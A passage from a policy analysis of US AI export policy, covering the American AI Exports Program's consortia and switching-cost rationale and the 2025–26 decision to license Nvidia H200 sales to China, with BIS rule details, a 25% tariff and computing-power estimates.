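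| Applications | Software for uses such as health care, farming or defence | Same as for data |

The 51% hardware rule is awkward because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Suppose a package includes $100 million of hardware, of which $60 million is Taiwanese-made chips. If none of the chips' value counts as American, the US share cannot exceed 40%. The department counts American parts, assembly and services associated with manufacturing, so some of Nvidia's work in California might qualify, but the department did not explain how to treat chip design. It can also accept a proposal below 51% or reject one above it.

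An American company can meet the ownership rule for open-weight models by deploying, adapting and supporting a model that someone else developed. It could build a package around a French open-weight model, but not one from DeepSeek. The department barred companies from countries of concern from joining as members, subcontractors or local partners. But it asked applicants to disclose any hardware such companies provide, which implies it might accept some.

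A consortium of companies makes the proposal. Its anchor member must be an American company with no foreign parent and experience of selling abroad. The biggest supplier in each layer must also belong to the consortium. There is no minimum number of members and one company can cover several layers, so a large cloud company could in principle supply nearly everything itself.

Foreign companies can join, and in exceptional cases they can be the main supplier of hardware or models. The department calls such suppliers National Champion Enterprises and allows them to play this role only in packages for their home country. For example, a French developer could provide the models for a package sold in France, but not for one sold in Morocco.

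### Selection and federal support

The Secretary of Commerce chooses the packages after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The Commerce Department said it would not use a scoring formula or limit the number of winners, and would designate any proposal it judged to be in the national interest. It would consider compliance with the programme's rules, the goals of the order, national security and cybersecurity.

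Applicants had to name at least one target country or region and the foreign competition there, but they did not need a buyer. The department wrote that a proposal would generally be stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. This test is sensible because it would direct help to places where Huawei or another Chinese company has a real chance of winning. However, the department did not require proposals to meet it, and said it could designate packages for any foreign market.

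Trump ordered several agencies to support the chosen packages. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes the Action Plan's list of these agencies. The Export-Import Bank can provide loans and loan guarantees. The International Development Finance Corporation can buy shares, share financing with other lenders, or insure investors against political risks such as a foreign government seizing a data centre. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

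The order provided no new money for this, so the agencies have to use their existing funds. They keep their own standards for deciding whom to finance.

The Secretary of State leads the diplomacy through an existing group of agencies, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group. The State Department is also supposed to study foreign regulations that make American products less competitive and to encourage partner governments to adopt rules that suit American systems. Commerce officials present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu" and introduce companies to foreign officials.

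The scheme, originally called the American AI Exports Program, also gives companies priority when they apply to BIS for export licences. This could help in the Gulf, where every large shipment of advanced chips needs a licence, but it matters little for chip sales to India or Poland, which no longer need one. Priority affects only the order in which BIS handles applications. The Commerce Department warned applicants that designation would not guarantee a licence, financing, diplomatic help or a sale.

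### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The programme began slowly. Companies could not apply until 1 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order, and the call for proposals closed on 30 June. In October 2025 the International Trade Administration (2025), which promotes exports for the Commerce Department, had asked the public how the call should work. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment from a think tank that favours a hard line on China, supported the scheme as a chance to "cement" America's lead.

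The programme received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times as many as expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) also reports that officials worried about having too few staff at Commerce and State to do the work.

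The department had intended to check each proposal within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. A complete proposal filed on the last day should therefore have received an answer by about 19 September. The department announced its first choices on 16 November, eight weeks later.

The programme's first selections were 33 consortia under 19 anchor companies. India New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the anchors, some of which lead more than one consortium. The other 45 applications had not necessarily failed, since more selections could follow.

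The software company Salesforce also leads a consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consortium's package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, and uses AI models from Salesforce and other companies. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. A foreign ministry that bought this package would mainly be renting software and might not need any chips in its own country. So a package can nominally cover the full stack but do little to spread American data centres.

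On 30 November the department was due to start accepting "on-demand" proposals, which companies put together for a particular deal and which need to include only the layers the customer wants. This makes commercial sense, since few governments are likely to replace all their technology at once, but it moves the programme away from selling a full stack.

The 33 consortia are sellers, and early reports of the announcement mention no foreign buyers, loans or sums of money, although by early December the companies had had less than three weeks to find any. Separately, a week after naming the consortia, the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) links that deal to Trump's 2025 economic agreement with the country and does not mention the export programme.

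The State Department was pursuing its own project, Pax Silica, a set of economic security agreements with partner countries. It expanded the project in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In August the department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). With several initiatives running at once, it will be difficult to tell which one led to a particular sale.

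### The argument from switching costs

Supporters think that early sales will influence what countries buy for years afterwards. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of the programme, hoped that the next generation of AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values", in a statement from the International Trade Administration. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from a think tank close to Trump, similarly expects American standards to spread along with the products. The argument runs as follows:

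1. A country that is building its first large AI data centres has little invested in any supplier, so modest help from Washington may tip its choice.
2. Once it has American chips, its developers write programs for them, often using CUDA, the software that Nvidia provides for programming its hardware.
3. Moving to Huawei's chips later would mean rewriting and testing those programs, retraining staff and perhaps running two systems for a while.
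4. The country therefore keeps buying American chips unless Huawei's are better or cheaper by more than the cost of moving.
5. Huawei sells fewer chips, has fewer customers to share its development costs, and attracts fewer developers to its own software.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect might be. A buyer has a financial reason to switch when:

Saving per chip × number of chips > cost of switching

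The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a second-tier country 50,000 H100s, which cost about $25,000 each. If Huawei offered the same computing power for 20% less, a buyer would save $5,000 for each H100 replaced. If switching from Nvidia cost $20 million, the buyer would break even at 4,000 H100s. A university that needed 1,000 would save only $5 million on chips and stay with Nvidia, while a national data centre that needed 50,000 would save $250 million and switch.

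A large buyer usually has more software to move than a university, so switching would cost it more. But a program needs rewriting only once, however many chips run it, so the cost of switching should rise more slowly than the savings. Lock-in is therefore likely to be weakest for the largest customers, who matter most to Huawei's sales. The Chinese government could also weaken lock-in by paying for part of the discount.

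In 2025 Huawei could not have offered many foreign customers such a deal. On Kessler's figures, its output would have covered only a fraction of China's reported H20 orders. Because Huawei could not meet demand at home, losing a sale in Malaysia would have done it little harm. Beijing might still send some chips abroad for political reasons, but factory capacity limited most of Huawei's business. American exports would limit Huawei's scale only once it could make more chips than China wanted to buy.

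Until Huawei is ready to compete, most countries that want advanced chips will buy American ones without Washington's encouragement. This is a problem for the programme, because its case for selling early rests on Huawei not being ready. Washington's help makes the most difference where the buyer has a serious Chinese offer, which in 2025 was more likely for networking equipment, cloud services or open-weight models than for the best chips.

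Models are also easier to replace than chips. A company whose application uses a model over the internet can often switch to another by connecting to it, adjusting the prompts and testing the results. Selling chips and models together might tie customers to both, but the Commerce Department did not require customers to buy every layer of a package. A customer that buys American chips can still run a Chinese model on them.

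### What would show that the programme works

The administration set no targets for market share in the order or the call for proposals, and it gave no agency the job of measuring whether switching costs were rising. The results it has published so far (78 applications and 33 consortia) show that American companies want federal support, but not whether foreign buyers are changing what they buy.

Chip sales outside the United States and China would be a better measure, but the closest published figures cover the whole world. In his letter on the H20, Moolenaar compared Huawei's expected output for 2025 with the number of AI chips that American companies would deploy. Huawei's share of the combined total would be about 1.4%. This rough baseline predates the programme's choice of any packages, so continued American dominance would not prove that the programme had worked. A loss of American market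 share would be more informative, because it would count against the theory that existing customers are locked in.

Another measure is the number of people who use Nvidia's software, but this shows popularity more than dependence, because many developers write in general-purpose tools that can run on several kinds of chip. A more useful measure would be how long a team takes to move a working product to Huawei's chips, and whether the product runs as fast afterwards. If such moves are becoming quicker and cheaper, the switching-cost argument is getting weaker even if Nvidia's user numbers are growing.

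Foreign use of Chinese open-weight models would show whether American influence extends beyond hardware. Downloads are easy to count but are a poor measure of use, since a downloaded model may serve a million customers or never be run. If developers in target countries increasingly run Chinese models on Nvidia chips, the programme may be protecting Nvidia's sales without giving the United States much influence over the AI that people use. Moolenaar raised a similar concern about selling the H20 to China.

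Sales that Chinese suppliers also competed for would provide the clearest evidence about the theory, and a dozen of them would be more useful than another hundred applications. Applicants had to name their foreign competitors, so the Commerce Department could record whether a buyer had a Chinese offer, which offer it chose and what federal help it received. The department could also check a few years later whether the buyer had stayed with American suppliers.

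### Objections and replies

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, accept the programme's basic logic but worry that the government will support deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce may be an example, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Federal help might still win it larger contracts or new customers, but a sale to an existing customer would be weak evidence that the programme worked. The department could reduce this problem by favouring on-demand proposals that face a Chinese competitor.

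Scarcity makes the problem worse. When TSMC's factories are full, every chip exported leaves one fewer for American companies to use at home. Supporters can reply that many exported chips stay under American control. In the Qatar deal, for instance, up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips are for data centres run by American companies, which also gain access to foreign electricity. This answers the concern better for American cloud companies than for a start-up waiting for its own chips. If the supply is fixed, export promotion only changes who gets the chips. It then makes strategic sense to send them to countries that might otherwise choose China, but little sense to subsidise sales to countries that wouldn't.

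Security in the host country is a separate worry. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies seeking advance approval had to meet a long list of fixed conditions, including having no windows in server areas. Under the export programme, applicants describe their own security measures and the American "or comparable" standards they will follow. The America First Policy Institute argues that "rigorous and consistent security rules" can prevent diversion. BIS can impose such rules when it grants a licence, as it does in the Gulf. But chips going to India or Poland need no licence, so the government would have to rely much more on the consortium's promises.

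Foreign governments have reason to hesitate before building public services on American AI, because Washington could restrict their access in a later dispute. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security argues that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from a rules-based export system. Another article there calls the breadth of an export-control order on models from the American developer Anthropic "unprecedented". A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the Action Plan's approach to international partnerships as "all sticks, few carrots".

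The programme partly addresses this fear. Foreign companies can join packages, and a customer can keep running an open-weight model on its own computers whatever the developer later decides. National champions can supply the hardware or models at home, but they need special permission and cannot use the programme to sell their models elsewhere. Federal loans are also an incentive, if the agencies provide them.

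The policy is supposed to work because leaving American technology will be expensive, but a cautious government wants to avoid being locked in this way. Better terms cannot fully resolve this conflict. If Washington makes switching easy, it may win more customers but keep fewer of them. India, for example, could reasonably buy American chips now and pay to keep its software compatible with other suppliers' hardware. Its purchases would count as a success in the sales figures, but it would remain free to leave.

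### Promotion abroad and denial to China

The Action Plan's two aims are compatible if the United States can control who uses its chips after it sells them. Washington keeps the best chips from China and offers them to other countries on condition that they also keep them from China. The restriction makes the offer more attractive because partners get something that Chinese companies cannot easily buy. It also leaves more chips for partners while supplies are short. Exports can also support the restriction, since a country with enough American chips has less reason to give Huawei its first large foreign orders.

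The Commerce Department pursued both aims on 16 November 2026, when it named the 33 consortia and BIS filed its rule on remote access and new licence requirements for five countries. The two measures fit together well in Malaysia, because the export programme requires an American anchor and BIS exempted American-headquartered companies from the new country requirement. If a Malaysian company will own the chips in a package, it needs a licence, but the consortium can ask BIS to consider the application early.

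This arrangement makes it easier for the US government to see who is using the chips, but the advantage for American cloud companies may make the offer less welcome in Malaysia.

The aims conflict when a larger volume of exports makes chips harder to track. Pressure to sell quickly will tempt the government to approve doubtful buyers, but investigating every buyer will lose some sales to less demanding suppliers. BIS has to handle the priority applications and look for smugglers at the same time. In September 2025, before the programme had received any proposals, CNAS (2025) called the bureau "chronically understaffed and underfunded" and said it focused on punishing violations after they happened.

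## The decision to sell the H200 to China

By October 2025 the United States was willing to sell China the H20, but Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia wanted to offer them a better chip and was working on the B30A, which used the newer Blackwell design and had about half the B300's performance at about half the price.

### The Blackwell chip that Trump withheld

The B30A, which is half of a B300, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 30,000, more than twelve times the H20's. Halving the chip was a weak safeguard, because a buyer could get twice as many for the same money. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, an Institute for Progress report by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, estimates that building a large cluster this way would cost only about 20% more. It also estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as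 China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. With B30A sales, the United States would gain only four times as much in the report's conservative scenario, and China would gain slightly more than the United States in an aggressive one.

On 29 October President Trump called the Blackwell chip "super-duper" and said he might raise it with China's leader, Xi Jinping, at their upcoming meeting in Busan, South Korea. After the meeting he told reporters that they had discussed semiconductors, but added, "We're not talking about the Blackwell" (Free Malaysia Today, *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi*, 2025). He described chip sales as a matter between China and Nvidia, with the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee". This understated his role, since Nvidia could not ship Blackwell chips to China without an American licence.

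*Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reported that Trump had wanted to discuss Jensen Huang's request to allow the sales. He dropped the subject after Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick all opposed the request. Lutnick had defended selling the H20 in July on the grounds that America should stay one step ahead of what China could build, but the B30A was several steps ahead. Huang said that same week that Nvidia had not applied for licences for its newest chips because Beijing did not want the company in China, so he seems to have taken his request to the president rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

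Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan. China halted its most sweeping export controls on critical minerals, and the United States paused for one year a rule that had extended its technology restrictions to more Chinese companies, according to TTNews' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. The administration was therefore willing to trade a security control for minerals, but not the chip restrictions Nvidia wanted eased. Apart from the April block on the H20, Busan is the clearest case in 2025 of officials putting security ahead of both Nvidia's wishes and the trade talks.

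### The announcement of 8 December

Less than six weeks later, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the US government. Other American chipmakers would get similar terms. He excluded Blackwell chips and the next generation, Rubin. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*). He added that he had told Xi, who "responded positively". He did not mention how good Chinese chips had become.

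The trade talks do not explain this decision as well as they explain the release of the H20. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Phillips-Robins (2025) points out that Trump had already won his truce without offering chips and seemed to get nothing for the H200. Phillips-Robins saw "little strategic logic" in waiting six weeks and then allowing the sales. But the truce was fragile. Officials were still working out the details of China's rare earth licences, Beijing was behind on its promised purchases of American farm goods, and the two leaders planned to meet four times in 2026. Trump may have wanted goodwill more than a particular concession, though that is hard to prove or disprove.

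Albergotti (2025), who broke the story, gives a more specific reason in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. According to the article, some White House officials thought the chip controls had more or less failed. They saw Beijing's refusal of the H20 as a win for Huawei, which no longer had to compete with that chip, and they reconsidered their approach. They hoped the H200 was powerful enough for Beijing to allow its import.

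This account points to one thing that had changed since July, China's willingness to buy the H20. But it reverses the usual logic of the controls by treating the chip's appeal to China as a reason to sell it. It also has no obvious stopping point, since the same reasoning would favour offering a Blackwell if Beijing turned down the H200 too. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, and if he was right, it succeeded.

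The H200 was also closer to the B30A than the difference in generation suggests. At 8 bits, half a B300 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second, and the H200 performs 1,979, or about 80% as many. The H200 also has 20% more memory bandwidth. At 4 bits, the B30A would run three times as fast as at 8 bits, while the H200 cannot calculate at that precision. But in December 2025 the Institute for Progress found no evidence that leading developers were using that extra speed to train large models. For the training methods of the time, the chip Trump approved was therefore not much less capable than the B30A, which his advisers had talked him out of selling.

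### Comparing chips and comparing systems

Two days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) gave Huawei a central role in the decision, citing one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. According to this person, Trump concluded that the sale carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from no exports at all to selling China everything, to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. The final decision fell between these, allowing sales of H200s to vetted Chinese customers but no sales of Blackwells.

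According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, officials had studied Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. According to other reporting, Huawei planned to make 600,000.

Yet Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025), dated the same day, described the H200 as "at least a generation ahead" of China's best technology. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one concerns chips and the other concerns systems. The article *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the 910C a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's. The CloudMatrix makes up for weak chips with numbers. Nvidia's rival product is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips with a TPP of about 40,000 each:

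- CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 12,032 ≈ 4.6 million TPP
- Nvidia's GB200 rack: 72 × 40,000 ≈ 2.9 million TPP

Huawei's system has about 60% more computing power on paper than Nvidia's, although each Huawei chip has less than a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. It needs more than five times as many chips and, by the figures in TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*, nearly four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra consumption is a tolerable handicap, but the number of chips is a more serious one. An output of 600,000 910Cs would fill about 1,560 such systems, and three million would fill about 7,800. McGuire expected Nvidia to make almost 300,000 comparable racks by 2027.

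A comparison of systems therefore shows what one well-supplied Chinese customer could buy, but it reveals little about China's total access to computing power, which the controls were meant to limit. The H200 would also still be useful, because a Chinese company could link about 290 of them to match the computing power of a CloudMatrix.

The comparison also does not explain why Trump allowed H200 sales but refused to allow Blackwell sales. The CloudMatrix competes with a Blackwell rack, so if Huawei's ability to match that rack made American sales safe, it would have justified selling Blackwells as well.

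The production estimate is more relevant, but it is hard to reconcile with the administration's earlier statements. An output of a few million in 2026 would be at least ten times the 200,000 Kessler had forecast for 2025. Officials may have had intelligence to support the estimate, but they published none. On the record, a White House spokesman said only that the administration was committed to "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security.

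If the unnamed source was right, officials looked at a measurable indicator before deciding. However, they had not named the indicator beforehand, and nobody outside the government could check their figure. The figure was also far above public estimates, and a higher figure favoured the sale.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation five weeks later. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials review an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. Applications that don't meet these criteria still face a presumption of denial.

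The softer policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so Nvidia cannot use it to ship H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia also still face a presumption of denial. BIS did not explain why it treats Chinese companies' foreign data centres differently, but officials may have preferred to keep the chips out of them because they compete with American ones.

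BIS capped each chip model's sales to China at half of its sales to American customers. The cap is stated in chips in the explanatory part of the rule and in TPP in the legal text, but the result is the same for a single model, since every H200 has the same TPP. The cap applies to total sales from the model's launch to the date of the application, not to each year's sales. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero, which discourages Nvidia from making another one.

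*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, which would cap China's purchases at one million. The true cap may be lower. The Institute for Progress estimated that Nvidia made about 2.7 million H100s and H200s worldwide in 2024 and 2025, so two million American H200s would leave only about 700,000 chips to account for all H100s and the H200s sold elsewhere. The cap will stop growing as American customers move to newer chips.

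Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for their advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The H200 and Blackwell chips both use TSMC's 4-nanometre process and compete for the same kind of memory. The condition, read strictly, would therefore rule out making new H200s for China whenever TSMC is at full capacity. But BIS did not say how to check this, as the Institute for Progress noted in a later report. The institute found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would take chips away from Americans.

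The conditions on customers require the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and submit the buyer's procedures for screening anyone who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must also name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Phillips-Robins doubted that the choice of approved customers mattered much, because the US government would struggle to stop chips from changing hands inside China.

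One of these conditions could restrict more than BIS seems to have intended. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on its H200s, because anyone could download them. BIS did not discuss open-weight models in the rule, and it would have trouble proving which chips were used to train one.

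Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes this as a check on "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications. The test would catch a chip that was more powerful than its stated specifications. It adds little protection for a chip as familiar as the H200, although it gives Nvidia another reason to bring the chips into the United States.

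Officials do not seem to have used case-by-case review to delay sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

### Limits drawn around two products

BIS named two chips as examples in the rule, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD advertises about 2,615 trillion operations per second for its chip at 8 bits, so the scores are:

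- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- MI325X: 2,615 × 8 = 20,920

The MI325X is 80 points, or 0.4%, below the limit of 21,000. The table compares both chips with Huawei's best and with the limits the government adopted in January. The tariff ranges come from the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation that imposed the 25% tariff.

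| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Tariff, lower range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Tariff, upper range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

The limit officials chose is 75% above the 910C in TPP and about twice as high in memory bandwidth. If they had based the limit on Chinese capability, they would presumably have set it only a little above the 910C, as Moolenaar had proposed in July. BIS gave no figure for any Chinese chip in the rule. Kessler said in the press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but he did not say which changes he meant.

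The tariff ranges are even stronger evidence that officials picked two products and wrote numbers to fit them, rather than setting out to tax a level of performance. The upper range is only 300 points wide and contains the MI325X, and the lower one contains the H200. The H100 has the same processing power as the H200 and qualifies for case-by-case review, but the tariff doesn't cover it because its memory is too slow.

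A more charitable reading is that the administration meant to sell chips one generation behind America's best. That would be a principle, but it would depend on Nvidia's product cycle rather than on what China can make. The TPP limit would also need updating, because once Rubin replaced Blackwell as the newest generation, the B300, a Blackwell chip, would be one generation behind but still at nearly three times the limit. BIS included no mechanism for raising the limit, or for lowering it if China fell further behind.

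### How the tariff collects the money

Charging Nvidia 25% of its Chinese revenue would have raised the same legal problems as the 15% arrangement for the H20, so the government used an import tariff. World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* (2026) describes the route:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to the United States.
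2. US customs collects 25% of their value.
3. A laboratory tests a sample.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to China under a licence from BIS.

Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback. Trump ruled out drawback in the proclamation so that the government could keep the duty on re-exported chips. He also exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies and several other domestic uses, so the duty applies to little except chips passing through the country.

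The tariff is not legally limited to chips bound for China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) warns that a company that brings H200s into the United States before selling them to a Polish customer, for example, will also pay it. That company can avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, but a seller to China cannot, because the softer licensing policy requires chips sold there to pass through the United States first.

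Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security. He argued that it would encourage companies to make chips in America. Peter Harrell, a Carnegie fellow who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, said it would do "absolutely nothing" to encourage this and seemed intended only to tax Nvidia's sales to China. The exemptions support his view, because a tariff that spares nearly every chip used in the United States gives American buyers no reason to prefer chips made there.

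At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, the duty would be $6,250, so a million chips would bring in $6.25 billion. That is far more than the H20 arrangement produced, and it gives the government the same awkward financial interest in approving sales.

The charge also works against the argument for selling. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 gives a buyer about 16% more processing power per dollar than the 910C, and 32% more memory bandwidth. If Nvidia passed the whole tariff on to its customers, the price would rise by a quarter:

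- Processing power per dollar: 1.16 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 0.93 of the 910C's
- Memory bandwidth per dollar: 1.32 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 1.06 times the 910C's

On paper, the tariff would eliminate the H200's advantage in processing and most of its advantage in memory. Nvidia would still have better software and more reliable chips, and it could absorb some of the cost. But a government trying to take customers from Huawei would not normally put a 25% tax on the H200. ITIF, which supported the sales, opposed the tariff for this reason and wanted officials to press Beijing for market access instead.

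### What the sales would add to China's computing power

The day before Trump's announcement, the Institute for Progress published the most detailed estimate of how much computing power each country would gain from chips produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would gain 1.3 to 4.0 times as much if American companies ran their Blackwells at 8 bits, or 2.1 to 6.7 times as much if they made full use of the faster 4-bit mode.

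These ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand. The estimates are based on the assumptions that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have spent on B30As, that Beijing would add subsidies of up to $15 billion, and that smugglers would still bring in some Blackwells. In some scenarios, chips made for China also replace chips for American customers. The ratios leave out the chips both countries had already installed, so they exaggerate how quickly the overall American lead would shrink.

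McGuire made a simpler estimate, assuming that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split those chips equally, each would get 750,000. That is nearly three times the capacity of the largest data centre at the time, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. McGuire chose the three million figure as an illustration, and BIS later set a cap that would allow perhaps a third of that number.

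A sale of one million H200s is therefore a better test of the policy as BIS wrote it. How much it would matter depends largely on which forecast of Huawei's 2026 output is right:

- One million H200s: 1,000,000 × 15,832 ≈ 15.8 billion TPP
- 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, as reported: 600,000 × 12,032 ≈ 7.2 billion TPP
- Three million Ascend 910Cs, as officials reportedly believed possible: 3,000,000 × 12,032 ≈ 36.1 billion TPP

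The H200s would more than triple the total under the lower forecast and increase it by 44% under the higher one. A 44% increase is still substantial, but it makes the sale look much less reckless. It was therefore important to get the disputed estimate of Huawei's output right, and Congress would have learned more from a published figure with some evidence behind it than from any comparison of chips.

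Phillips-Robins thought the panic was premature and that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which model was sold. If the Commerce Department approved a couple of hundred thousand, Chinese companies would benefit, but the United States would probably keep a large lead. Many of the chips would only replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. Because the licence requirement remained, officials could limit each licence, attach conditions or revoke it. He expected small approvals to follow a large promise, as had happened in the Gulf.

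The H200's age might seem to limit the damage further. Nvidia advertises its Blackwell systems as 30 times faster than the H200 at running models. The Institute for Progress took that figure apart. Nvidia had compared Blackwells at 4 bits with H200s at 8, which accounts for a factor of 2. It had also assumed that H200s work poorly in large groups, worth a factor of 3.5, and had ignored the H200's lower price, worth 2.5:

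30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

A Blackwell system would then give a buyer only about 1.7 times as much performance for the money. The adjustment for large groups is the doubtful one, because Nvidia no longer seems to sell the equipment it once marketed for closely linking 256 H200s, and Chinese engineers might or might not be able to recreate it. Without that adjustment, Blackwell's advantage is 6 times. For large models that must respond quickly, industry experts put the advantage between 2.5 and 5 times. Either way, withholding Blackwells would make China's computing power more expensive without putting comparable performance out of reach.

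### The case for selling

Huang made the usual diffusion argument that chip sales keep China dependent on American hardware and fund American research. He said that controls and Beijing's response to them had cut Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market from 95% in 2022 to almost nothing. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country". In its statement on Trump's decision, Nvidia said the Commerce Department would vet the customers and called this a "thoughtful balance".

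David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, focused more on Huawei. With American chips locked out, Huawei had its home market to itself. It could use the profits to improve its products, and its customers would find and help fix faults in its software. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) describes the strategy as bringing American competition to that market. Each customer that chose Nvidia would deprive Huawei of money and experience, making it a weaker competitor abroad later.

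This is a better argument than an appeal to jobs or revenue, but, as with the H20, it works only if Huawei loses sales. The officials' belief that Huawei could make a few million chips supports the argument, because Huawei might have trouble selling that many, but the reported figure of 600,000 undermines it. Beijing can also require companies to buy Huawei's chips first and fill the gap with Nvidia's, as it had already signalled it would. Phillips-Robins thought the strategy would work best alongside tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, so that Huawei lost customers and could not easily expand its factories. But Washington would find it harder to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls after relaxing its own.

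Opponents also questioned the idea that the controls had failed. In Senate testimony quoted by Albergotti, Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS said the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China without the controls. He cited Chinese executives, including DeepSeek's CEO, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that money was never the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The controls did not stop China from developing good models, but that doesn't show how much faster its progress would have been with more chips.

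Sacks himself had doubts four days after the announcement. On 12 December he said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", and suggested that they had worked out what Washington was trying to do. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling them there.

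## How Beijing responded and how many chips were delivered

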